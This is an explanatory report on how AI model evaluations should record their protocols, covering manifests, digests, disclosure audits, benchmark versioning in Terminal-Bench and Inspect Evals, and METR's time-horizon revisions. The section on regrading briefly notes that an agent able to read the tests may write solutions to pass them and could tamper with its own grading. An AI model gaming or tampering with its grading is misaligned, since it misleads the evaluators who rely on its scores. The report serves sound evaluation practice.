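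How much it matters to use the same protocol depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing models should set the same number of tries and spending limit for all of them in advance. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability should put a lot of effort into testing each model, but the effort doesn't have to be equal because they aren't comparing models. A buyer should tune a product about as much as their company would in ordinary use.

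### Recording the effort

The network asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded as well as the ones they kept, whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them. To make unequal effort visible, a tailored result also needs:

- the number of configurations tried for each model, including abandoned ones
- the tokens and money spent on tuning, separately from the cost of the final run
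- the hours people spent on it, and whether the model's developer helped
- any special features used, and whether ordinary customers can use them too
- the rule for deciding when to stop

With these records, an evaluator can report the best score after one try, after five and after 20, much as ARC Prize reports scores at several levels of reasoning effort. If A leads B at every point, unequal effort probably doesn't explain the lead. If B's score was still rising when the budget ran out, its final score is weak evidence of how high it could have scored.

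## How should a protocol be written down, and how much do published evaluations disclose?

Several dozen settings can change a score, and prose is a poor way to record them. Authors forget some, and readers can't easily compare two descriptions setting by setting. A manifest lists every setting under a fixed name in a machine-readable file, so anyone with two manifests can find the differences in seconds.

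### A worked manifest

Suppose a team wants to know how well an agent can repair accounting software. It has written 60 tasks, called Ledger-60, and plans three trials per task with a hosted model called Lumen 4. (The benchmark and the model are fictional, and real digests are much longer than the ones below.) The manifest starts with the model and the inference settings:

```yaml
model:
  provider: Example AI
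  requested_name: lumen-4-2026-09-14
  router: none
inference:
  temperature: 1.0
  top_p: 0.95
  reasoning_effort: high
  max_output_tokens: 32000
  stop_strings: none
  seed: not_supported
```

The model name includes a date because the provider could point plain "lumen-4" at a newer model. Without the seed line, a reader couldn't tell whether the service accepts no seed or the team forgot to record one. *SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing speech and audio models, uses the value "not_applicable" for the same reason.

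Next comes the scaffold:

```yaml
scaffold:
  name: ledger-loop
  commit: 4f9c2e1
  uncommitted_changes: false
  system_prompt: sha256:a41d...
  tools: bash
  max_steps: 150
  long_output: first 5000 and last 5000 characters
  full_context: end the trial
  helper_models: none
```

The commit identifies the code only if the team ran exactly that code, and programmers often fix a small problem and start the run without committing the change. Logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open evaluation framework, can include the commit and a "dirty" flag that shows whether the folder contained uncommitted changes or extra files (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.log*). If the flag is true, the commit alone is not enough to recover the code.

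The commit already covers the step limit and the rule for long output, but the team repeats them so that a reader can compare two scaffolds without studying both programs. Any such list will omit some details of a scaffold.

The task and environment settings follow:

```yaml
task:
  benchmark: ledger-60
  commit: 91be07d
  items: 60
  item_list: sha256:0c77...
  trials_per_item: 3
  agent_memory: erased before every trial
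environment:
  image: ledger-env@sha256:e2f8...
  processor_cores: 4
  memory_reserved_gb: 4
  memory_kill_limit_gb: 12
  time_limit_minutes: 120
  clock_runs_while_waiting_for_model: true
  internet: off
```

The number of items isn't enough to identify them. If the team later replaces two broken tasks, the benchmark will still have 60 items, but the digest of the item list will change.

The last part of the protocol is the scoring:

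```yaml
scoring:
  verifier_commit: 91be07d
  success: every test passes
  time_runs_out: test whatever the agent has left
  refusal: failure, counted separately
  crash: failure, counted separately
  retry: lost connection only, at most 2 per trial
  judge_model: none
  score: successes divided by trials
```

The team can write everything so far before the first trial. After the last trial, it adds a second file with the results:

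```yaml
run:
  protocol: sha256:77c3...
  started: 2026-10-05 08:00 UTC
  finished: 2026-10-06 02:40 UTC
  model_name_returned: lumen-4-2026-09-14
  trials: 180
  passed: 99
  wrong_result: 66
  out_of_time: 9
  refused: 4
  crashed: 2
  retries: 5
  input_tokens: 214000000
  output_tokens: 9600000
  cost_usd: 786
files:
  requests_and_replies: sha256:b90a...
  final_code: sha256:1d5e...
  result_per_trial: sha256:c6f2...
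```

The score is 99/180, or 55%. A reader who thinks the two crashes shouldn't count against the model can calculate 99/178, or 55.6%, without asking the team. The cost assumes $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Prices change, so the token counts will stay useful longer than the dollar figure. The saved requests and replies show what the model received, and another evaluator can regrade the work from the final code.

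### Write down the value, not the default

If the team left out the temperature, the provider's default would apply, and anyone who reused the file after that default changed would get a different protocol without warning.

The task files of lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI's program for running benchmarks, rely on many defaults. According to the program's *Task Configuration Reference*, if a file doesn't set the number of worked examples, the prompt includes none, and if it doesn't set the number of repeats, the model gets one attempt per item. *Your First Task*, also from the program's documentation, gives a complete sample file for the GSM8K maths problems. The file specifies greedy decoding and a blank line as the stop sequence, but it doesn't set a maximum number of output tokens, which greatly affected Verma's scores on the same benchmark.

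Inspect partly solves this by keeping two lists of a task's arguments, one with only what the user typed and one that also includes the defaults. Readers can then see both what somebody chose deliberately and what the software used. But a framework can fill in only its own defaults. If a request contains no temperature, Inspect cannot directly find out which one the provider applied, so the evaluator should always specify the temperature in the request.

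Words such as "auto" and "latest" have the same problem, because they are instructions for choosing a value. Verma's guide includes an otherwise detailed sample record that lists the number format of the model's cache as "auto" and the version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, as "2.x". Either entry could stand for several different set-ups, though the sample is only an illustration.

### What a digest proves

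SHA-256, the usual method for calculating a digest, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible digests, so the chance that two given files share one by accident is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>.

If the team had recorded its image only as "ledger-env:latest", anyone who followed its instructions after the maintainer moved the tag would get different software without knowing it. With the digest, they would either get the original image or see the download fail.

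Many tools accept both kinds of name. For example, Meridian Labs' software for running tasks in the format of the agent framework Harbor lets users select a version of a task collection by digest, revision number, tag or "latest". The statement "We used the published tasks" therefore doesn't identify the version used, even if everyone downloaded the tasks from the same place.

A digest proves less than it may seem to:

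- It shows that two files are identical, but an image with a broken verifier has a perfectly valid digest.
- It doesn't preserve anything. If the maintainer deletes the image, the digest can only help someone recognise a surviving copy, so the evaluator should archive one.
- It doesn't prove that the run used the image. Software that copies the digest from the running container prevents honest mistakes, but a dishonest evaluator can still type in another one.
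- It covers only the files in the image. If the agent installs a package from the internet during the task, the digest is no help in finding out which version it got.

Conversely, two images with different digests may behave identically. Building an image twice from the same instructions often gives two digests, if only because the files have different dates. Sharing the finished image is therefore better than sharing the instructions for building it.

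The digest of a single settings file can also miss changes in other files that the settings refer to. A task file in lm-evaluation-harness can inherit settings from a second file and use Python functions from a third to write prompts or calculate scores. If somebody edits the scoring function, the task file and its digest stay the same. Recording a commit for the whole folder avoids this problem.

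### Fix the protocol first, then record the run

The Ledger-60 team keeps two files because plans and events are easy to confuse afterwards. Suppose 20 trials run out of time and the team repeats them with a limit of 180 minutes. A single file written at the end might give the limit as 180 minutes, and readers would not learn that most trials had only 120. If a protocol file written beforehand gives the limit as 120, readers can see the change by comparing the two files. Verma likewise advises evaluators to create the record before launch and add the digests of the output files afterwards.

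Peng and colleagues apply this idea strictly. Their system commits a record before it generates any output that counts towards the score. The record has two parts, which they call contracts. The execution contract fixes the model *M*, the software it runs on *R*, the hardware *H*, the numerical precision *Q* and the inference choices Π. The scoring contract fixes the dataset *D*, the rule *O* for extracting the output, the normalisation *K* and the metric *E*. The score is then

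*s* = *E*(*K*(*O*(Predict(*M*, *R*, *H*, *Q*, Π, *D*)))).

The steps run from the inside out. The model makes its predictions, *O* extracts the answers, *K* removes differences that shouldn't count (such as capitalization in a transcript), and *E* calculates the result. Changing any of the nine components creates a new claim, even if the model and the metric keep their names. The system requires a new record and a new run identity for any change made after the record is committed.

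A small test goes through the same steps before a full run, which doesn't start if the test fails. Fixed programs do all the scoring. AI agents help install the models and choose among registered procedures, but they can't write new scoring rules during the evaluation.

Results for three text-to-speech systems under this shared protocol differed from the published ones by only 0.02 to 0.52 points, though this is a small sample. A good record is still useful when the differences are small, because readers can check it for an ordinary explanation.

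Such strictness can waste time and money when evaluating agents. If a time limit turns out to be too short 15 hours into an 18-hour run, starting again wastes most of a day and several hundred dollars. Inspect instead allows changes during a run. Its log keeps the original settings and records each change with its time, author and reason, as well as the limit each trial ran under. This seems good enough for a team's own experiments. For a published comparison between models, a fresh run is better, so that every trial follows the same protocol.

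Even a complete manifest isn't enough to reproduce the output word for word. Verma distinguishes it from a "replay bundle", which also contains the order and timing of requests, the batches in which the server processed them, the state of its caches and of the random-number generators, and an image of the whole environment. Users of a hosted model can't obtain most of this.

### What existing formats capture

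A team doesn't normally have to invent its own format, as the Ledger-60 team did, but existing formats cover different parts of an evaluation. Harbor packages each task as a folder, which according to its *Overview* contains the instruction, a settings file, a definition of the environment, a solution and a test script that writes the agent's reward to a file. The table compares this package with three other formats that people or programs write before or during a run.

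| Format | Model and inference | Scaffold | Task | Environment | Scoring | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness task file | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Harbor task package | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspect log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| SURE-EVAL record | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two describe a test that anyone can give to any model, so it makes sense that they don't name one. In lm-evaluation-harness, the model goes into a separate run file, along with the seeds and the number format. The sample in the harness's *Configuration Files* gives the model as "gpt2", with no revision. Task files have their own version number, which authors should raise after any breaking change, but this depends on someone noticing that a change is breaking.

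Harbor likewise defines the agent separately from the task. However, users can override the limits in a task package. Meridian Labs' *Task Parameters* includes options that replace a task's processor and memory settings. Prime Intellect, whose software can also run Harbor tasks, ignores the time limits by default, reasoning that task authors chose them for Harbor's own system. Harbor itself lets users multiply the time limits for a whole job. Two teams can therefore correctly report the same package digest even if they ran the package with different limits, so the manifest has to include both the digest and the limits that actually applied.

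An Inspect log comes closest to the Ledger-60 manifest. It records the versions of the installed packages, errors that led to retries, cases in which another model was used instead, and the limit that ended each trial. If somebody later corrects a score, the log keeps the old value and can include who made the change and why. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that extracts the configuration of a finished run.

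But Inspect's default settings leave out some of the most useful evidence. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls. An evaluator who wants to know exactly what the model received at step 90 has to turn on full logging in advance. The log also describes the container by its type and configuration file, so if that file refers to an image by tag, the evaluator has to add the digest separately.

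The SURE-EVAL record is just as thorough, but it is designed for speech and audio models, which don't need a scaffold with tools and step limits. For agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checking of results, and permissions. The card is meant as a checklist for people, so it would complement a machine-readable manifest but couldn't replace one.

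Two other projects collect results after publication. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a public collection of results, with converters for several frameworks and leaderboards. One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that Arcadia Impact, a third party, tested Grok 2 on the GAIA benchmark with Inspect version 0.3.87 and got an accuracy of 3.8%. Such records make results from different sources easier to compare, but a converter can't supply a setting the original source left out.

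Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, build on this collection by adding benchmark descriptions and noting what is missing. They also trace each score to its exact source. For example, they trace "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to an accuracy score that the testing company Artificial Analysis listed for part of MATH-500. The cards name the missing settings for researchers and give other readers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." They don't cover decisions made before a run, which Reuel and colleagues leave to preregistration.

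### Checks that stop a bad run

A format helps only if people fill it in, and software can check this. Verma recommends automatic checks that fail a run if:

- a required field is missing
- a version can move, for example because it is a branch name such as "main"
- a digest doesn't lead to an existing file
- the scorer has no version

Most of these checks should come before the first trial, when a mistake can be fixed without rerunning anything. The digests of the output files need a second check at the end. Verma's guide doesn't include software for this, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi published a 90-line program with their audit of benchmark papers. The program rejects a manifest if, for example, the number of items isn't a whole number.

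Such programs check the form of an entry, not its meaning. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's program accepts a temperature of 999. They deliberately left out checks for implausible values because they didn't want to decide for readers which settings are merely odd. In Verma's sample record, the digest for the chat template begins e3b0c44298fc, which is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The sample values are made up, but a real record would contain the same digest if a script calculated it before writing the template to the file. That record would pass all four checks as long as the empty file existed.

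People are also more likely to produce complete manifests if they don't have to write them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer small additions to two open agent tools, about 30 lines each, that save a manifest after every run. In their audit, they found many omissions but no false statements, and concluded that automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. That seems right for omissions, but they didn't repeat any of the evaluations, so they would have missed most false statements.

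### The audit of twelve papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored papers on five fields. Each field got 1 if the paper and its public code disclosed it fully, 0.5 if they disclosed part of it, and 0 if they disclosed none. A paper's score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it. The eight agent papers included those that introduced SWE-bench, the web-browsing test WebArena and the general-assistant test GAIA. Four older papers introduced HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP, which test single answers and so have no scaffold.

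| Field | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers got any credit for reporting the cost of running the models, and none gave a digest for its environment. The gap in average scores comes from fields other than the scaffold, especially cost and the description of the benchmark, although the agent papers did slightly better on inference settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field lowers the agent papers' average, but their figures don't support this, as the average would be 0.36 without that field.

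SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest scores, at 0.20. The SWE-bench paper reports the number of problems (2,294) and that each model used greedy decoding and wrote one patch per problem. It doesn't give the dataset or grader version, the test date, or the number of tokens used. AgentBench, a set of tests in eight environments, had the highest score, 0.70, partly because it counts how often attempts ended in each of five ways, such as an invalid action or a full context.

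A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, and some decisions look inconsistent. AgentBench and SWE-bench both describe greedy decoding and a single attempt, and neither names the engine that ran the open models, yet AgentBench got full marks for inference settings and SWE-bench got half. MBPP got full marks for cost because it reports the computing power used in training, but SWE-bench got no marks even though it also reports some training costs.

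These inconsistencies are too small to explain the gap between the two groups. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor might change two or three entries. Moving one entry by half a point changes the agent papers' average by 0.5/(5 × 8), or 0.0125, so three such changes would leave it between 0.34 and 0.41. If MBPP scored zero for cost, the older papers' average would fall only to 0.59.

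The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. The audit covers twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, including two that the auditor had to judge from an abstract and the public code. It leaves out the later papers and company announcements where most scores appear. Many of those describe their scaffolds in more detail than the original SWE-bench paper does.

### What a hundred thousand results leave out

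Reuel and colleagues looked at those later scores on a much larger scale, applying Evaluation Cards to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

For ordinary tests, the standard required reporting only the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. The token limit was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. Agent evaluations also had to report the scaffold, a plan and the limits on the agent, but none reported the plan or the limits.

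Developers disclosed fewer evaluation settings for their own models than third parties did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

Some of these settings may be public but missing from the collection. If a company gives the temperature in a footnote and nobody copies it into the collection, the setting counts as missing. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting, but their figures could overstate how much evaluators fail to publish. The figures are a better measure of what a reader can find when comparing scores in one place.

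A survey of the papers themselves also found large gaps in disclosure. Verma cites Pape and colleagues, who identified 9,018 papers whose authors had run language models on their own machines. Of the papers published without code, only about 36% named the inference engine. A third of the published code repositories didn't list the other software they needed.

Missing settings matter more because other teams have rarely reproduced the reported scores. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in protocol probably explain many of these, but the threshold doesn't account for chance. If a model solves half the items on a 60-item benchmark, two runs of the same protocol would differ by more than five percentage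 points about half the time.

Leaderboards could improve disclosure without running any models or waiting for developers to agree on a standard. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards ask for a manifest with every score, check it automatically, and show readers which fields it contains. Leaderboards could also group results that share a benchmark version and a scaffold, so that readers can see which scores are comparable.

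## When a protocol changes, which old results still count?

A manifest can show that two scores came from different versions of a protocol, but readers still need to know whether the difference matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation doesn't affect old scores, but doubling the time limit may make an old score a poor guide to how the same agent would do now. Throwing away all results after every repair would be safe, but so expensive that maintainers would avoid making repairs.

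### Rerun, regrade or reuse

*Continuous Benchmarks* describes the versioning scheme that Terminal-Bench's developers began using in August 2026. They give every task a three-part version number, such as 1.0.0, so that people know what to do with old results.

| Number that goes up | What has changed | What happens to old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First (1.0.0 to 2.0.0) | The agent's instructions, files, tools, time or memory | Rerun the agents |
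| Second (1.0.0 to 1.1.0) | The verifier, for example because it rejected correct work | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (1.0.0 to 1.0.1) | Nothing that should affect a result, such as the documentation | Reuse the results |

The verifier runs only after the agent has stopped, so the evaluator can keep the agent's work and regrade it with the new verifier.

The collection of tasks also has a version number, which is set by the largest change to any one task. Changing one task's instructions is enough to move the collection from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, even if the other tasks stay the same. Readers can therefore tell from the collection's number that scores may not be comparable, and from the tasks' own numbers how much work an update requires. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, compares the two versions task by task and reruns or regrades only where necessary.

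Suppose a collection has 100 tasks, each model makes five trials per task, and a trial costs $2. Testing one model costs $1,000. An update then changes the instructions for 6 tasks and the verifiers for another 10, and leaves 84 unchanged. The evaluator reruns 30 trials for $60, regrades 50 and reuses 420. For a leaderboard of 20 models, the reruns cost $1,200, compared with $20,000 for rerunning every trial. Regrading takes some computing power, and more if a judge model does the grading, but it is usually much cheaper than running the agents again.

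The new score combines all three groups. Suppose a model passed 250 of its 500 original trials (50%), including 215 on the 84 unchanged tasks. Regrading raises its passes on the ten tasks with new verifiers from 20 to 32, and rerunning raises its passes on the other six from 15 to 18. The updated score is 265/500 (53%).

Twelve of the 15 extra passes come from the new verifiers, because the agent's work is the same as before. The other three could easily be luck. Chance alone gives the difference between two sets of 30 trials a standard deviation of up to √(2 × 30 × ¼), or about 3.9 passes.

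### When regrading works

Regrading requires the files the agent produced. According to Harbor's *Regrade*, the original trial must have finished, and every file the new verifier needs must be in the saved record. If a trial fails these checks, Harbor doesn't regrade it and reports why. Harbor can't yet regrade tasks with several separately run steps.

The new verifier must also run in its own container, because the one where the agent worked no longer exists. Terminal-Bench 3.0 was designed to allow this. At the end of a trial, it copies the agent's output to a second container, where the verifier checks it. The outputs it saves include databases, mathematical proofs and images of whole virtual machines. A verifier that has to inspect a running program is harder to support, because saved files don't preserve it.

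Regrading can also give the wrong result if the agent could see the old verifier. An agent that reads the tests may write its solution to pass them, and might have written a different one for the corrected tests. The same problem arises if the verifier gives the agent feedback between attempts. Running the agent and the verifier in separate containers largely prevents this and also makes it harder for the agent to tamper with its own grading.

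Harbor describes a regrade as a prediction of what the trial's result would have been with the new verifier. It stores the new result separately, with a link to the original trial, which it leaves unchanged. The original result is therefore still available if the new verifier also turns out to be wrong.

### Old trials from a model that has changed

Reusing old trials assumes that the model hasn't changed, and an evaluator can't be sure of that with a hosted model. Suppose a fault in the provider's service now makes the model in the example ten points worse on every task. The fault would lower the score from a full rerun by about ten points, but it would lower the updated score by only 0.6 points, because only 6% of the trials in that score are new. The evaluator might also wrongly blame the revised instructions for the poor results on the six rerun tasks.

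An evaluator can check old results by rerunning some of the unchanged tasks. Rerunning ten of the 84 tasks would cost another $100 per model. With 50 new trials and 50 old ones, the standard error of the difference could be as much as ten percentage points, so this would catch only a serious fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar comparison between an evaluator's early results and published scores, to check whether a provider is serving a degraded model. The record should give the date of each trial and show whether the evaluator ran, regraded or reused it for the current version.

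If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun it. Its old score can stay on the leaderboard for the old version. The evaluator can also compare the model with newer ones on the 94 tasks that don't need new runs, as long as they clearly label the comparison as covering only those tasks.

### What happened when Terminal-Bench repaired 28 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out on 6 May 2026, before the new numbering scheme existed. It repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. To measure the effect of the repairs, Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on both versions.

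The order of the agents barely changed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means an identical order. No agent moved by more than three places.

The scores changed more than the overall ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code gained 12.1 points and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, dropped slightly. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. The broad ranking from version 2.0 was therefore still useful, but the size of a lead and the order of two close competitors were not reliable.

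Five tasks, whose success rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, account for 62.7% of the total change across the repaired tasks. In many of the failed trials, the agents had probably produced valid solutions that the old verifier rejected.

The paper lists which parts of each task the team repaired, so we can see how the August scheme would have handled this update. Seventeen tasks had changes to the agent's instructions, files or resources and would have needed new runs. Six had changes to the verifier but not to anything the agent worked with. For the other five, the list shows changes only to the known correct solution, which agents don't use, so the old results would have been reused.

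| What the August scheme would require | Tasks | Average success on 2.0 | Average success on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 17 | 28.8% | 45.1% |
| Regrade | 6 | 37.5% | 59.7% |
| Reuse | 5 | 51.0% | 44.3% |

In the last row, success fell on four of the five tasks and rose on none. If the scheme worked perfectly, that row would differ only by chance. Half of the drop comes from overfull-hbox, where a broken installation had let wrong results pass. Reusing the old results would have kept those false passes. The smaller drops on the other tasks could be due to chance.

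The scheme seems to have a weakness, because Terminal-Bench allows reuse of old results after repairs to an unreliable known solution or after pinning the versions of outside software. Such changes usually shouldn't affect a result, but they can if the same fault also affected the verifier. An easy precaution is to regrade a few saved trials even when only the third version number has changed. If any marks change, the update needs a new first or second number.

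The scheme also gives maintainers a reason to change the tests rather than the instructions when the two conflict, because changing the tests requires only regrading. Z.ai, which published its own repaired version of the benchmark, added the tests' hidden requirements to the instructions. The Terminal-Bench team more often relaxed the tests, because telling the agent what the tests check can give away part of the solution. But it would be a mistake to change the tests just to save work if the instructions were wrong.

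### Is a bug fix a small change?

Under the August scheme, version 2.1 should have been numbered 3.0, because many of its tasks needed new runs. The developers had used three-part version numbers before, but Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* linked them only to branches and individual code changes. Such numbers can identify a version exactly without showing which old results are still valid.

Other organisations use similar version numbers with different meanings. The International Network's guidance uses the first number for significant changes to an evaluation's design, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, which covers more than 200 tasks for the Inspect framework, uses a number and a letter, as in "3-D". The number goes up whenever a change could make results incomparable, and the letter goes up when a change affects how people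 start the test, such as renaming a setting.

| Change | Terminal-Bench | International Network | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a verifier that rejects correct work | Second number | Third number | Number |
| Allowing more time | First number | Probably second number | Number |
| Correcting the documentation | Third number | Not specified | No change |

The network's convention makes sense for ordinary software, where a bug fix normally makes the program do what its users already expected. In an evaluation, however, a bug fix can change the result a lot. Repairs to the verifiers of two Terminal-Bench tasks, polyglot-c-py and polyglot-rust-c, raised their success rates from 5% to 80% and 67%, which adds about 1.5 points to the benchmark's average score. A reader who saw only the third part of the version number change might reasonably assume that the scores were still comparable.

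The network separately advises evaluators to consider whether a bug requires rerunning part of an evaluation, but its version number doesn't record the answer. Inspect Evals gives a clearer warning because it raises the number for any bug fix that affects results, though the number doesn't show whether regrading would be enough. Terminal-Bench's scheme is the most useful of the three for people who have saved their trials. Whichever scheme a benchmark uses, its maintainers need to publish what each number means, because "1.0.1" could mean "reuse everything" in one project and "some scores are wrong" in another.

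### Why the next version was 4.0

Terminal-Bench's developers called the version after 3.0 "4.0" rather than "3.1" because changes to the agents' resources require new runs. The new version removed 8 of the 74 tasks in 3.0, fixed 19 others, and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, but added no new tasks. The developers acknowledge that the name may confuse people who expect a new first number to mean a sequel.

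The longer limit could affect even agents that used to finish early, because Terminal-Bench 3.0 told agents how long they had.

When developers remove tasks, evaluators can calculate the new score from the old trials without running anything. Two of the eight were "saturated", meaning that every current model the developers considered solved them in all five trials. If a model solves 25 of 74 tasks (33.8%), removing two that it always solves lowers its score to 23 of 72 (31.9%). Terminal-Bench lists the removals among the breaking changes that require reruns. They do make the old and new totals incomparable, but without the other changes, the trials on the remaining tasks would still have been usable.

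The removals can also favour some models over others. A weak model that never solved the two saturated tasks loses nothing when they are removed, so the gap between it and the strong models narrows slightly. The developers also removed two tasks because of refusals, which helps any model that used to fail them by refusing.

The next release changed only the second part of the version number. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to the benchmark, reports that version 4.1 came out in November with the same 66 tasks and improved verifiers. Agents that had already run on 4.0 should mostly have needed only regrading.

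### Running models under both versions

When a change requires new runs, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests comparing an old model with a new one by running either the old model on the new version or the new model on the old version. Its example is MLE-bench, whose timeout rose to six minutes in February 2026, one week after the previous version. Someone who tested GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

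Either method works for a few models, though using the old version means keeping its bugs. For a long series of results, running every model again may be too expensive or impossible. The evaluator can instead run some of the models under both versions (overlap runs) to estimate how much the change affected scores.

The comparison should be made item by item. For each item *j* that appears in both versions, let *d<sub>j</sub>* be the model's success rate under the new version minus its success rate under the old one. With *n* items, the estimated effect and its standard error are

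*D* = (1/*n*) Σ *d<sub>j</sub>*,  SE(*D*) = *s<sub>d</sub>* / √*n*,

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences.

Comparing the two versions item by item is much more precise than treating their scores as unrelated. Items usually vary a lot in difficulty, but a hard item tends to be hard under both versions, so its difficulty cancels out when one success rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model's success rates on them have a standard deviation of 0.40. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of items, the standard error of their difference would be √(2 × 0.40² / 100), or 5.7 points. If the item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of only 0.15, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. A four-point change would be hard to distinguish from noise with the first method but fairly clear with the second.

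The formula treats the items as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. Close variants of the same item should be grouped before calculating the error, because ten variants of one task don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

The evaluator then has to repeat this for several models, since the effect may not be the same for all of them. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to their 19 agents:

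new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

The line therefore predicts a score of about 64.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for an agent that scored 60% on version 2.0. But Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code scored more than seven points above the line, and the two weakest agents lost points when the line predicted a gain. The line summarizes the group's change reasonably well but is poor at converting individual scores, so a leaderboard shouldn't list converted scores as if they were measurements.

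Overlap runs are most informative if they include strong and weak models from several developers, and any closely ranked models whose order matters. Both versions of the protocol should run in the same week, in case a hosted model changes.

### METR changes its tasks and its software

In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, changed both the tasks and the software it uses to measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation framework, to Inspect.

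METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Two models were about to be withdrawn, so METR tested them on the new tasks while it was still using Vivaria.

Some estimates changed substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. To find out how much of the change came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. It also ran three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives those three models' horizons in minutes.

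| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

If METR had compared only the first and last columns, it couldn't have separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the new framework. With all four columns, o3's higher horizon clearly seems to come from the new tasks, because changing the framework lowered its horizon on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones.

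METR also compared success rates task by task. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. The other three models showed no significant difference. Only three of the 170 tasks had significantly different success rates, no more than expected by chance. METR concluded that the framework had a relatively small effect, and that most of the changes in its estimates came from the new tasks and random variation.

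The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but this offers limited reassurance. The intervals are wide mainly because a different set of tasks could have given different estimates, but many of the tasks stayed the same. For GPT-5, the old interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so even a 55% increase fell within it.

When METR changed its method, its estimate of the trend since 2019 stayed the same, but its estimate of the trend since 2023 changed. Over the longer period, the horizon still doubled about every 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for three early models and combined them with the new ones. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. Earlier citations of the long-term figure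 did not need to change, but anyone citing the figure since 2023 needed to say which version it came from.

### When only the calculation changes

On 3 March 2026, METR changed its published horizons again without rerunning or regrading anything. To estimate a horizon, it fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

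Here *t* is the time a human would need, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty for large values of β, which made the curves too flat. The strongest models succeeded on most of the tasks, so their curves fell to 50% near the longest task lengths in the data, and flattening the curves moved that point to even longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models.

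Terminal-Bench's three categories don't cover this case, because every trial and every mark was still valid but the published result was wrong. The right response was to recalculate the result, which METR could do easily because it had saved the outcome of each attempt. An evaluator who had kept only the final horizons would have had to run the models again or guess at a correction that differed between models.

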